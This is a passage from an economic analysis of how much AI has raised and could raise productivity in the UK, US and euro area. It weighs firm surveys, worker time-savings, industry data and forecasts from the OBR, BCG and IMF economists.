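Executives report much smaller effects. Yotzov and colleagues asked them how AI had changed sales per employee at their firm over the past three years. They found that 89% saw no effect (the paper's first version said more than 80%, a figure still in circulation), and most of the rest reported a gain. Converting the answers to numbers gives an average gain of 0.29% across all firms. The American, British and German averages were nearly the same, so on this evidence AI has not yet given American firms an advantage over British or German ones. Over the next three years, executives expected larger gains of 2.3% in the United States, 1.9% in the UK and 0.9% in Germany.

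If firms that don't use AI gained nothing, a 0.29% gain across all firms works out to about 0.4% for each firm that uses it, a tenth of the European estimate. Both studies measure sales per employee, so the gap doesn't come from different definitions of productivity. Executives may have been thinking mainly of recent chatbots, whereas the European survey also covers older software. Sales per employee can move by several percent in an ordinary year, so a manager could easily miss a 4% gain that built up slowly. But the European method probably exaggerates the effect, and the typical firm's gain seems likely to be below 4%.

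Two further studies test only whether AI use and productivity are correlated. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, by Colajanni for Eurochambres, the association of European chambers of commerce, finds that labour productivity is higher where more firms use AI, especially for image recognition and for automating processes. It uses fixed-effects regressions, which remove differences between groups that stay the same over time, but this cannot show which came first, since a good year also gives firms the money to try new software. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds no consistent link between deeper use of AI and revenue per employee among large American companies, and suggests that outside the technology sector, firms with less productive staff may find AI more attractive.

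Gains may also come late. In what economists call the productivity J-curve, firms' measured productivity dips before it rises because they first spend time and money on training, data and new ways of working. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review of firm studies, includes a study of American workplaces in 2017 and 2021 in which older workplaces lost productivity after adopting industrial AI and gained only later. If gains do come late, surveys taken soon after firms adopt AI would understate its eventual effect.

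### How a large gain on a task becomes a small one for the economy

The trials and the firm studies can both be right. Allas's *AI and productivity* describes a "ladder of leakage", in which part of each gain disappears between the task and the worker, the team, the firm and the economy.

Suppose a consultancy's employees each work 40 hours a week, and AI cuts the time it takes to draft a report by 40%, as in Noy and Zhang's trial. An hour of drafting now produces 67% more. But each employee spent only five hours a week drafting before using AI, so it saves them two hours, before any time spent checking its output. Hazan cites a 2026 study by the software company Workday in which reviewing and correcting AI's output used up 37–40% of the time it appeared to save. At 40%, each user saves 1.2 hours, or 3% of the week.

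If 40 of the 100 employees use AI, the firm frees 48 of its 4,000 hours. Its gain depends on how employees use that time. A consultant who finishes a report on Thursday instead of Friday may still have to wait for a partner to approve it, and the firm may have no extra client to serve. If half the freed time leads to extra work, the firm's output per hour rises by 0.6%. If firms like this one produce half of their industry's output, and industries like this one produce 40% of the economy's, the national gain is about 0.1%.

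| Level | What reduces the gain | Rise in output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Task | – | 67% |
| Worker | Drafting is an eighth of the job, and checking uses up 40% of the time saved | 3% |
| Firm | 40% of staff use AI, and half the freed time leads to extra work | 0.6% |
| Industry | Half of output comes from firms like this one | 0.3% |
| Economy | 40% of output comes from industries like this one | 0.1% |

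These invented numbers illustrate where the largest improvements could come from. An AI tool that drafted reports instantly would save five hours instead of two and multiply every later figure by 2.5. If everyone in the firm used today's tool and all the freed time went into extra work, the firm's gain would be five times as large.

Workers can also use the time AI saves to improve the quality of their work rather than do more of it. Social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute that AI transcription would let them spend more time building relationships with the people they help, but Parker reports that some managers hinted at larger caseloads. Larger caseloads would raise measured productivity at first, but the gain would shrink if social workers burned out and left.

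Researchers have most directly measured how gains from AI shrink between individual tasks and finished products in the software industry. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. The number of code changes they made rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code, and the cumulative rise reached 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with agents that work on their own. According to a summary by MIT Sloan, developers using AI worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases.

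Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the human work that surrounds coding, such as deciding what to build and testing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that extra AI is a poor replacement for missing human work. A standard production formula with this elasticity is

output = (s × C^(−3) + (1 − s))^(−1/3)

where C is the amount of code relative to before, s is coding's original share of costs, and the human work stays the same. If s is one half and C is 2.8 (a rise of 180%), output rises by 24%, not far from the 30% increase in releases. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. App stores suggest a further loss after release, as the number of new apps has grown moderately but people's total use of apps has not.

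Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, find even smaller gains at the company level. They followed 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 and compared those that introduced AI coding tools early with those that did so later or never. After firms introduced coding agents, their developers wrote 30% more lines of code, but the number of finished pieces of work in the firms' tracking systems did not rise significantly, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. Code review became the bottleneck, as reviews took longer and a larger share of the code needed corrections. The increase in code is smaller than in the GitHub study partly because Chen and Stratton average over everyone in a firm, including developers who rarely use the tools.

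The gain to the whole economy can be larger or smaller than the gains inside individual firms. A firm that becomes more productive can take customers from weaker rivals, which raises average productivity even if the rivals don't improve. Allas cites research finding that the growth of more productive firms added 0.6 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 2011 and 2019, and the closure of less productive ones added another 0.5, together nearly half of total growth. In markets where customers seldom switch supplier, the same improvement inside one firm raises national productivity much less.

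An effect that economists call Baumol's disease works in the other direction. Suppose people spend half their money on software and half on care, and productivity doubles in software but stays the same in care. The price of software halves. If people buy the same amounts as before, software falls from a half to a third of their spending, so the next doubling of software productivity adds less to productivity across the economy.

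### Spending ahead of the gains

British firms appear to be spending money on AI before they have learned to profit from it, according to The Productivity Institute's *Businesses are investing in AI faster than they can make it pay*, published in October 2026. The paper draws on international studies and interviews with experts in business, academia and government. It reports that 89% of organisations use AI somewhere, 46% have moved beyond pilot projects, and about a quarter have changed how they work to make the most of it, but only 6% get at least 5% of their profits from AI.

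The 89% is far above the ONS's 35% for British firms with ten or more employees, so it probably comes from organisations that are larger and keener on AI. Profit is also an imperfect sign of productivity. If every law firm learned to draft contracts in half the time, output per hour would rise, but competition would push down the price of contracts, so clients would receive most of the benefit and no firm's profits would rise.

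The Productivity Institute estimates that closing the gap between what AI could do for British businesses and what it now delivers would add 0.5–0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth. That would be a large increase, because UK output per hour has grown by only about 1.2% a year since 2019, even on the ONS's revised figures. The estimate is of potential gains, not gains firms have already made. Bytes Technology Group, a British technology company, commissioned the research.

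The researchers mainly advise redesigning whole processes instead of adding AI to individual tasks. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) supports this with 66 interviews at 58 companies that use its model, Claude. The most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs around AI. Companies described few layoffs but less hiring, much as in Denmark. Anthropic sells AI and interviewed only its own customers, so the companies are unlikely to be typical.

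Evidence from the European firms is less clear. Aldasoro and colleagues find that AI's effect on productivity was 5.9 percentage points larger for each extra 1% of total assets a firm invested in training, and 2.4 points larger for each extra 1% invested in software and data. Spending on reorganisation made no significant difference. That may be because redesigning a process mostly takes managers' time, which would barely show up in a firm's accounts. The training result may partly reflect better management, since firms that train their staff well are probably better managed in other ways too.

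## Is AI already visible in national productivity figures?

AI is probably visible in the UK's figures for computing and data services, but these industries are small, and most of the recent rise in British productivity growth came from elsewhere. In both Europe and the United States, productivity has grown faster in industries that use more AI, though the link looks too strong for AI alone to explain.

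Batten treats AI as a general-purpose technology, one that spreads to most industries, keeps improving and makes further inventions easier, as steam, electricity and computing did. In the American computer boom, productivity rose first in the industries that made chips, hardware and software, and only later in those that used them most. If AI follows the same pattern, the first gains should appear in the companies that build or host it.

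### Computing and data services in the UK

Batten compares how much each industry added to annual growth in output per hour in 2010–19 and in 2023–25. An industry's contribution depends on both its size and its productivity growth. The contribution from computer programming and consultancy rose tenfold, but only from 0.01 percentage points a year to 0.10. Information services, which include data centres, went from reducing growth to adding 0.06 points a year. AI's direct contribution must be smaller than the two industries' combined 0.16 points, because much of their work does not involve AI.

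Pittaway and Hunsaker look at the whole information and communications sector and find much less change. The table gives contributions in percentage points a year. Batten measures output per hour, while Pittaway and Hunsaker measure output per job.

| Industries | Source | Before | Recently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programming and consultancy | Batten | 0.01 (2010–19) | 0.10 (2023–25) |
| Information services | Batten | below zero (2010–19) | 0.06 (2023–25) |
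| All information and communications | Pittaway and Hunsaker | 0.4 (2016–19) | 0.5 (2024 Q3–2026 Q2) |

Much of the difference probably comes from telecommunications, which Batten leaves out. Statisticians counted wider coverage and faster broadband as extra output in the 2010s, so telecoms companies made a large contribution then. Computing can therefore have improved a great deal even though the sector as a whole adds, in the Resolution Foundation's words, "only marginally more" than it did before generative AI. The Productivity Institute's *Q2 2026* is consistent with this, estimating that the sector added 2.8 points to productivity growth between 2019 and early 2026, or about 0.45 points a year.

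A sector whose contribution has barely changed can explain much of Britain's productivity growth but very little of the recent pickup. Pittaway and Hunsaker find that output per job fell by 0.6% a year in the two years to mid-2024 and rose by 1.3% a year in the next two, a swing of 1.9 points. Finance's contribution rose from -0.7 points a year to zero, retail and wholesale's from -0.2 to 0.2, and hospitality's from -0.2 to zero. Together they account for 1.3 points of the swing, about two thirds.

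Output in finance, a heavy user of AI, fell by 8.3% over 2023 and 2024 and then grew by only 0.2% in 2025. The sector's improvement is the end of a slump more than strong growth, though it could look like an effect of AI. Shops and restaurants mostly use free AI software, if they use any.

Over the two years to mid-2026, 12 of the 19 sectors added to productivity growth. Gains this broad could come from AI, since a general-purpose technology should eventually help almost everyone, but they are hard to attribute to AI when so few British firms use it extensively. In a July survey that Pittaway and Hunsaker cite, 17% of businesses thought AI had raised their revenue per employee over the past three years, while 62% expected it to do so over the next three.

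### Do British industries that use more AI do better?

Batten also plots the change in each industry's contribution against the share of its firms that had used AI by December 2025. Contributions tended to rise more in industries where more firms had used AI. If there were no real link, chance would still produce one at least this strong about 6.5% of the time (p = 0.065). AI use accounts for only a tenth of the variation between industries (R² = 0.10).

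Those two statistics imply a sample of about 34 industries, so two or three unusual ones could create the link or hide it. The sample also appears to include computing, where companies both sell AI and use it heavily, so some of the pattern may come from AI producers. Batten describes it only as a correlation.

The evidence from individual industries is mixed. Office administration and business services, which do a lot of work that AI can automate, held productivity back in the 2010s and now add to it. Finance reduced productivity growth in 2023–25, although its AI use would suggest a gain. Batten suggests that mismeasured output or other problems in finance may be hiding AI's benefits. That is possible, but the improvement in office services could likewise have causes unrelated to AI.

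Aubrey (2026), in *Is AI observable in the UK productivity statistics?*, uses a method that also counts shifts of workers between sectors and changes in relative prices. Manufacturing appears to have raised UK productivity in the official breakdown, but in Aubrey's it lowered productivity by 1.2 points between 2019 and 2025 because its share of the workforce fell so much. Finance, professional and scientific services, and information and communications together added two points. Finance performed strongly in Aubrey's analysis of 2019–25 but was a drag on productivity in Batten's analysis of 2023–25.

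Within information and communications, the two fastest-growing parts were telecoms and information services. Aubrey attributes some of the telecoms growth to a new price index, which has fallen by 21% since 2019. If customers' bills had stayed the same, the fall alone would have raised measured output by 27% (1 / 0.79 = 1.27).

He links the growth in information services to data centres, which employ few people for the value of the computing they sell. Each new one raises national output per hour even if nobody else becomes more productive. But his two examples, a Google site in Hertfordshire and one run by the cloud company Nebius, opened in 2025, too late to explain much of the growth since 2019. Data centres may contribute more over the next few years, as companies had plans for nearly 100 more, worth £36.4 billion, in August 2025.

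John Van Reenen's study of payroll data found a strong rise in output per worker. He credits some of it to government investment and planning reform, but adds that "we might be witnessing the first macro-economic flowers of the AI boom". Aubrey set out to test that suggestion and doubts the government's contribution. The government's budget for 2025–26 added only about £10 billion of investment, and its main planning law did not take effect until December 2025. Ruling out those explanations makes an AI effect more likely, but this is weak evidence because a recovery from the 2022–24 slump could also explain the rise.

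The most recent output figures are more consistent with an effect from AI. Reuters reports that information and communications supplied almost half of the UK's growth in the second quarter of 2026. Output in computer programming and consultancy rose by 3.8% in the first quarter and 3.7% in the second, or 7.6% over the six months. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles report that the largest contributions in the third quarter came from administrative and support services, information and communications, and professional services. Batten and Aubrey had already seen possible signs of AI in these industries.

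Hargreaves Lansdown reports that Skarica of Morgan Stanley expects the improvement in productivity to last, as gains did when computers spread through American offices in the 1990s. Robert Wood of Pantheon Macroeconomics is more doubtful, because few British businesses say that AI has reduced their need for staff, except in a few jobs such as junior software development.

All the industry evidence could still change. The ONS has so far moved only its national productivity figures to the new method, so Batten's and Aubrey's industry figures rest on the old estimates of hours. Output is also uncertain because, for periods since early 2024, the ONS's first estimates for each industry use turnover as a stand-in for value added. If a software company rents an extra £1 million of computing power to run AI and passes the cost on to its customers, its turnover rises by £1 million but its value added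 doesn't change. Early figures could therefore overstate output growth at companies that sell AI. Pittaway and Hunsaker took a first look at the fuller data for 2024 and found their main conclusions held, but the same check isn't yet possible for 2025 and 2026.

### Time savings by country

Surveys of American and European workers by Bick and colleagues offer another way to estimate AI's effect. In the week before the survey, 37.1% of American workers had used AI, and these users estimated that it had saved them 6.1% of their working time. Averaged over all workers, including non-users, the estimated saving was 2.3%.

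| | Working time saved, all workers | In a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.3% | 55 minutes |
| UK | 1.8% | 43 minutes |
| Average of six European countries | 1.4% | 34 minutes |
| France | 1.0% | 24 minutes |

The UK had the highest figure of the six European countries and France the lowest. Most of the difference between countries comes from how many people use AI, since users in every country saved between 4.8% and 6.1% of their time. Bick and colleagues conclude that AI use is associated with US productivity being 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points higher relative to the European countries.

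That conclusion holds only if workers use all the time they save to produce more, or if they work fewer hours and their employers record the reduction. Consultants who finish a report early but have to wait for a partner's approval neither produce more nor have fewer hours recorded.

Time saved in some public services may not show up in productivity figures, even if workers use it well. Nobody buys services such as defence and policing at a market price, so statisticians commonly measure their output by the cost of providing them. If police officers write their reports faster, measured productivity stays the same.

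Time that AI saves one person can also become work for another. *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey, 2026) gives the example of Sullivan & Cromwell, a Wall Street law firm that filed an emergency court motion containing citations invented by AI. Opposing lawyers found the mistakes. The lawyer who drafted the motion might well have told a survey that AI had saved several hours, but the opposing lawyers would have spent some of that time checking it.

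Frey calls the work of checking AI's output a "verification tax", and believes it will keep the gains below those of the computer boom. A search engine could bring up an irrelevant source but didn't invent one, and a spreadsheet did its sums correctly. A language model can produce a convincing error, so someone with the knowledge to do the work has to check it. He accepts that checking takes little work where results are easy to test, as in routine customer support. The need for checking should also fall as models make fewer mistakes. He doesn't estimate the size of the tax across the economy. His argument is a good reason to count only part of the 2.3%.

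### Faster growth in industries that use AI

If saved time does become output, industries that use more AI should have had faster productivity growth. Bick and colleagues tested this using output per worker in ten industries in 29 European countries (the 27 EU members, Norway and Serbia, but not the UK). They compared productivity growth with the share of firms using AI in 2025, after allowing for each country's and each industry's typical growth. Danish retailers, for example, stand out only if their productivity grew faster than growth across Danish business and across European retailing would suggest.

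For the United States, only one figure per industry was available, so the analysis compared each industry's growth with its own 2015–19 trend and measured AI use by the share of workers, instead of firms, using it.

| | Period | Extra growth in output per worker where AI use was 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 2015–19 | 0.4–1.0 points (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Europe | 2019–24 | 2.4–5.0 points |
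| Europe | 2022–24 | 2.2–5.2 points |
| United States | 2019 Q4–2025 Q3 | 3.7 points |
| United States | 2022 Q4–2025 Q3 | 2.9 points |

The figures are totals for each period. The European figures are ranges because the results depend on whether the researchers exclude extreme values and the volatile utilities industry. The first row is a placebo test. Hardly any firms used modern AI in 2015–19, so a strong link in those years would have meant that something else, such as better management, was making the same industries grow faster. The researchers found no clear link, which supports their interpretation.

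The placebo test offers limited reassurance because its estimate for 2015–19 is imprecise. In the main version, 10 points more AI use went with 0.25 points of extra growth a year, and the published p-value implies a confidence interval of about −0.5 to 0.95 points. The equivalent estimate for 2019–24 is 1.0 points. The test therefore cannot rule out that a link almost as strong existed before AI.

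The test also cannot rule out reverse causation in the later years. Eurostat measured AI use in early 2025, after the growth that AI is supposed to explain. Industries that did well in 2022–24 would have had more money to spend on AI by 2025, which would produce the same result.

The size of the estimates is the most serious problem. If ten more firms in every hundred use AI and the whole industry becomes 2.2–5.2% more productive, those ten firms must have improved by 22–52%, assuming they are average-sized. If they are large and produce a fifth of the industry's output, they must still have improved by 11–26%. The European firm study described earlier found a gain of only about 4%, which was probably too high. The American figures have the same problem. A gain of 2.9% from ten more users in every hundred workers means each user became about 29% more productive, but users report saving only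 6% of their time.

The surveys and the industry data both link AI use to productivity gains, but the industry estimates are about five times as large as the savings workers report. Bick and colleagues consider the two sources broadly consistent. Workers' answers would miss some gains, such as those from new products or fully automated processes, but probably not four fifths of the total. It seems more likely that industries that use a lot of AI were also growing for other reasons. The researchers say their estimates do not establish cause and effect.

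### How much of the American pickup is due to AI?

American productivity growth has clearly risen. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026), an analysis for the Kansas City Fed, reports that output per hour grew 1.2% a year in 2010–19 and about 2.5% a year from the third quarter of 2022 to the second quarter of 2025. AI is an obvious possible cause, because the later period began just before ChatGPT's release.

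The rise is concentrated in a few industries, however. Çakır Melek and Miller find that the industries with the lowest contributions, which together produce about 64% of output, make a combined contribution to growth of zero. The top contributors are retail, information, professional and scientific services, and real estate. These four also led in the 2010s, and their contributions have nearly doubled on average.

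In two of these sectors, information and professional services, the gains appear to come from AI. Data processing, hosting and publishing have replaced broadcasting and telecoms as the main contributors within information, and computer systems design has become one of the main sources of gains in professional services. But mining and the makers of non-durable goods, such as food, have also improved, and manufacturing's contribution has risen more than that of the information sector, which uses more AI. An industry can also use a lot of AI but be too small to affect the national total. Across industries, AI use explains 19% of the differences in productivity growth but less than 3% of the differences in how much each industry's contribution has changed.

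### Working harder or working better?

Output per hour can rise for a while because companies get more out of the same staff and machines. A restaurant that fills its empty tables serves more meals per hour without any new technology, but it can't repeat that gain once the tables are full. The San Francisco Fed's productivity series tries to remove this effect, which it calls utilisation. The table breaks down average growth in US business over the four quarters to mid-2026.

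| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Working staff and machines harder (utilisation) | 1.5 |
| Capital deepening and skills | 0.9 |
| TFP after adjusting for utilisation | −0.4 |
| Growth in output per hour | 2.0 |

On these estimates, three quarters of the growth came from more intensive use of existing resources. That fits the slow hiring of the past few years, since employers who hire few people while demand grows need more output from their existing staff. Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, reports that US GDP grew by 2.1% over the same four quarters while employment rose only modestly.

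The negative TFP figure does not mean that American companies have become less efficient. Nobody records how hard people work, so the San Francisco Fed has to infer it, and its quarterly TFP estimates are noisy. The adjusted series fell at an annualised rate of more than 2% in both quarters of 2026, after rising at a rate of 2.35% in the third quarter of 2025. AI itself may also explain part of the weakness, because the national accounts miss much of what companies invest in setting it up.

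Frey uses an earlier reading of the same series to argue that AI has done little so far. He contrasts annualised headline growth of 1.8% in the last quarter of 2025 with cyclically adjusted growth of 0.2% over the year, and calls both labour productivity. The 0.2% is adjusted TFP. Fleming reports in *Q1 2026* that labour productivity had risen by 2.5% over the year. The mistake matters because TFP leaves out the effect of new servers and software.

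His scepticism still mostly holds after the correction, at least for companies that use AI. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at American firms for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and found that most adopters rent AI from suppliers, so they add little capital of their own. Any gain they make should therefore appear mainly in TFP, which has been flat or falling after adjustment. The survey also found that measured gains lag behind those the executives think they have made.

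A slow start would not be unusual. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate whether the economy is in a period of high or low productivity growth. With data to the end of 2025, the model gives a 57% chance of a high-growth period based on labour productivity, but only 21% based on adjusted TFP. Labour productivity also pulled ahead of TFP from about 1996. The model's results were uncertain then too, with data ending in 1997, just before several years of fast growth.

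The comparison is encouraging, but it starts from a boom that economists already know took place. Labour productivity can also outpace TFP because companies have invested in equipment that never pays off, and economists can't yet use the model to distinguish this from a boom. Fortune (2026) reports an estimate that technologies typically take 20 to 30 years to spread, so a three-to-five-year lag for AI would be very short by past standards.

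The adjusted series ends in June 2026. Output per hour then grew quickly in the third quarter. The BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave a first estimate of annual growth, which the agency soon raised to 2.4%. Until the adjusted figures cover that quarter, it is not clear whether the latest jump came from better technology or even harder work.

### Is AI the main driver?

The surveys can be used to estimate roughly how much AI adds to growth in each economy. Time savings have built up over the roughly three years since ChatGPT's release, so dividing the total by three gives an annual rate. The highest estimate in the table assumes that all the saved time becomes output, and the middle one assumes that half does, which is a guess. The lowest comes from the executives, who on average thought AI had raised sales per employee by 0.29% over three years.

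| Percentage points a year | Highest | Middle | Lowest | Recent growth in output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| UK | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Euro area | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The euro-area row uses the average for the six European countries, which is probably a little high because it includes the UK and Sweden. Recent growth is for the year to the third quarter of 2026, except in the UK, where it is the average since late 2024. The American figure covers only non-farm business, so it is probably slightly higher than a whole-economy figure. If AI's benefits have accelerated, a three-year average will understate its current effect.

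Adding a separate figure for data centres would count some gains twice. When a bank pays for an AI service, the value of the time its staff save has to cover the cost of the servers before the bank is any better off, so that value already includes the servers' contribution. It doesn't include AI services sold to households and foreign customers, so the American estimates are somewhat too low.

AI is probably not the largest source of current productivity growth in the UK, the United States or the euro area. In the middle estimate, it supplies about 15% of productivity growth in the UK, a sixth in the United States and a quarter in the euro area. It could be the largest single source in the UK or the United States only near the top of the range. In the euro area, the highest estimate is more than half of all productivity growth, but only because growth there is so weak. The overall conclusion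 could change if company accounts matched to records of AI use showed that firms turn most of the saved time into extra sales or shorter hours.

American productivity growth was 1.3 percentage points higher in 2022–25 than in 2010–19, and AI accounts for about 30% of that increase in the middle estimate. AI is probably a contributor but not the main cause, especially as much of the pickup began before generative AI and a lot of the latest growth seems to come from utilisation. Several quarters of rising adjusted TFP while utilisation holds steady would be stronger evidence that AI is contributing.

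The claim is harder to judge in the UK. Growth of 2% is 0.7 points higher than the 1.3% a year of 2009–19, and AI's 0.3 points would be around 40% of that pickup, which could make AI the largest single cause. Compared with the slump of 2022–24, the pickup is much larger, and most of it came from finance, retail and hospitality. The ONS's new industry figures, due in March 2027, should help. If the improvement since 2024 is concentrated in industries that use AI heavily, even after leaving out finance's recovery, AI would become the leading explanation. The euro area has had no pickup, since its recent growth of 0.8% is slightly below its average since 1995.

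**AI as the explanation for the gap with the United States.** Using AI, Americans save 0.9 percentage points more of their working time than Europeans do. Spread over three years, this accounts for at most 0.3 points of the annual growth gap with the euro area, which is about 1.6 points. If half the saved time becomes output, AI explains about a tenth of the gap. Executives reported almost the same gains in every country, which suggests that AI explains none of it. AI's share of the gap in productivity levels is smaller still. Euro-area output per hour would have to rise by 26% to match the American level, and equal time savings would raise it by less than one point. The UK's growth gap with the United States is only about 0.4 points, and the difference in time savings explains about a fifth of it if half the saved time becomes output.

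By contrast, Bick and colleagues find that AI could have added 3.2 percentage points to American productivity growth relative to Europe's since 2022. That is about 1.2 points a year, or three quarters of the growth gap with the euro area. They multiply the 11-point difference in AI use between the US and Europe by an estimate, from American industry data, of the link between AI use and productivity growth. The result holds only if each additional user becomes nearly 30% more productive. Comparing AI use in 2025 with productivity growth in 2025–27 would remove the doubt about which came first. If the link were still as strong, and firms that started using AI became anything like 30% more productive, AI would be the main reason that Europe is now falling further behind.

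## How much could AI add over the next decade, and would it narrow the gap?

Most forecasts of what AI will add to annual productivity growth over the next decade fall between about 0.2 and 0.8 percentage points. That would matter a great deal in economies that grow by 1% or 2% a year. But it would narrow Europe's gap with the United States only if AI added more in Europe than in America, and most of the evidence suggests it will add less.

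### The usual method

Forecasters mostly start from individual tasks and multiply four numbers:

gain in TFP = share of work exposed to AI × share of that work where firms adopt it × labour cost saved × labour share of total costs

Work is exposed if AI could speed it up. Forecasters measure exposed work by its share of the wage bill, so an hour of a lawyer's time counts for more than an hour of a receptionist's. Firms will not use AI for all of this work, because in some cases it costs more than it saves. The forecasts include the labour share because wages are only part of production costs. If a task makes up 1% of an economy's costs and AI halves the cost of that task, the economy can produce the same output with 0.5% fewer resources, which is a rise in TFP of about 0.5%.

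The formula gives a one-off gain, which forecasters spread over five or ten years to get an annual rate. For Noy and Zhang's writers, the saving to use in the formula is the 40% fall in time. Using the equivalent 67% rise in output per hour is an easy mistake and would overstate the gain by two thirds.

The table works through the method twice, with invented inputs.

| | Low inputs | High inputs |
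|---|---|---|
| Share of work exposed | 20% | 50% |
| Share of exposed work where firms adopt AI | 25% | 60% |
| Labour cost saved | 25% | 40% |
| Labour share | 60% | 60% |
| Gain in TFP over ten years | 0.75% | 7.2% |
| Gain in output per hour after investment responds | 1.25% | 12% |
| Output per hour, percentage points a year | 0.1 | 1.1 |

Each input in the high case is at most two and a half times its value in the low case, yet the resulting gain is almost ten times as large. Neither set of inputs is absurd. The formula therefore does little to settle how much AI will add, and most disagreements between forecasters are about its inputs.

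The second-to-last row includes the effect of the extra investment that higher TFP eventually brings. As in the rearranged production formula, this means dividing the TFP gain by the labour share, which cancels out and leaves exposure × adoption × saving. A forecast gain in output per hour can therefore be two thirds larger than a forecast gain in TFP based on the same assumptions about AI.

Multiplying those three inputs also gives the share of all labour cost that AI saves. In the low case, that share is 1.25% after ten years, but workers' own estimates in the surveys are already higher, at 1.8% in the UK and 2.3% in the United States. Either the low case's inputs are too low, or much of the time workers save does not become output.

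### The main forecasts

The economist Daron Acemoglu makes the best-known case for low inputs in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He argues that early trials mostly tested tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success, and that AI will save less on harder work, where the right answer depends on context. In *AI and Growth* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use the same framework with inputs they think fit the evidence better, and estimate a much larger gain. Their comparison of AI with electricity and computing also suggests a large effect.

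The OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026) describes a similar split among outside estimates. Those based on cautious assumptions about how many tasks AI can affect put its contribution at under 0.2 percentage points a year, while optimistic ones go up to 0.8.

International Monetary Fund economists Misch, Park and colleagues (2025) expect AI adoption to raise Europe's productivity by about 1.1% in total over five years. Their estimate, in *How Europe Can Capture the AI Growth Dividend*, combines how exposed each occupation is to AI, how much companies would save by adopting it, and the average gain in each job.

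Forecasts from consultancies tend to be higher. BCG's *The UK's £1 trillion AI opportunity methodology* multiplies the same kinds of inputs and gets 0.3 to 0.8 points a year for the UK up to 2036. BCG calls this conservative because it allows only for what AI can do now, and says the OECD's scenarios for the UK are higher because they assume more capable models. BCG advises companies on using AI, so it has a commercial interest in a high estimate.

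| Source | Economy | AI's contribution, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Misch and colleagues | Europe | 0.2 over five years |
| BCG | UK | 0.3–0.8 to 2036 |
| Encompass | EU | 0.7–1.4 to 2030 |
| Misch and colleagues, including new inventions | United States | 1.0 in the long run |

The third row comes from Dupont and Pollack-Joyce's article for Encompass. They estimate that Europe now gains about €0.2 trillion a year from AI, and that this will rise by 2030 to €0.7 trillion if companies adopt AI slowly or €1.2 trillion if they adopt it quickly. With EU GDP at about €18 trillion, slow adoption adds 0.7 points a year and fast adoption adds 1.4. Even the slow rate is more than three times the IMF economists' rate. The current €0.2 trillion is about 1.1% of GDP, so by this estimate Europe has already had the whole gain that the IMF economists expect over five years. The article does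 not explain the model behind its numbers, so it is hard to say why they are so much higher.

Totals in pounds or euros can also mislead when they cover different periods. BCG's £1 trillion is the sum of ten years' gains. An extra 0.8 points of growth a year would make the economy about 8% larger in the tenth year than it would otherwise be, a gain of roughly £240 billion that year at today's GDP. Dupont and Pollack-Joyce's headline figure of €2.6 trillion appears to describe a single year, 2035.

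### The official UK forecast

The OBR's assumption matters more in practice than the others, because the government's tax and spending plans depend on it. If productivity growth were 0.5 percentage points higher than the OBR expects, annual borrowing could end up £50 billion lower. If it were 0.5 points lower, borrowing could end up £40 billion higher.

The OBR's November 2025 *Economic and fiscal outlook* cut the forecast for medium-term productivity growth from 1.3% a year to 1.0%, even though the OBR expected AI to start helping. Its central estimate had AI's contribution rising to 0.2 percentage points by the end of the five-year forecast. On those figures, AI would supply a fifth of productivity growth in 2030. The OBR expected a smaller boost than computing gave the UK before 2008. In its upside scenario, where productivity grows by 1.5% a year, AI contributes more and the damage from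 recent shocks fades faster.

A companion paper, the OBR's *Forecasting productivity* (2025), looks beyond the five years. Bloomberg Law's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025) reported the result as a lift of up to 0.8 points within ten years, mostly in the second half of the decade. That is the top of a very uncertain range. The OBR's long-run projection assumes much less, with TFP growth rising from 0.8% a year to 1.0% over the ten years after the medium-term forecast ends. The OBR attributes the rise to a growing effect from AI and a fading one from Brexit. If AI accounted for the whole rise, and nothing else had pulled growth down, its total contribution would be 0.4 points.

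The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published in October, leaves TFP growth at 0.8% in 2030. That figure was based partly on 0.2 points from AI, so the assumption presumably stands. The forecast for total productivity growth in 2031 is slightly higher than before, at 1.1%, but only because companies have been investing more than the OBR expected. The OBR expects expensive energy to lower total productivity growth to 0.7% in 2027.

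The OBR finished this forecast before it could use the ONS's new estimates of hours worked, which raised growth in output per hour between 2010 and 2024 from 0.4% to 1.0% a year. The forecast of 1.1% looked like a strong recovery from the old figure but is barely an improvement on the new one. If the 1.0% continued and AI added its 0.2 points, growth would exceed the forecast. But a higher forecast for output per hour would not necessarily mean a larger economy because, as the OBR points out, the revision barely changed growth in output per worker.

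The OBR's assumption of 0.2 points by 2030 looks low. Economics Observatory's *Is the UK economy well placed to benefit from artificial intelligence?* cites a Bank of England estimate from November 2026 that AI has already raised productivity at the firms it surveys by 0.1 to 0.2 points a year. If the rest of the economy resembles those firms, the OBR is assuming almost no further acceleration over the next four years. Yet the share of firms using AI rose from 15% to 30% in the two years to September 2026. The OBR has reason to be careful, since it has repeatedly forecast recoveries in productivity that did not happen.

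### Forecasts based on older models

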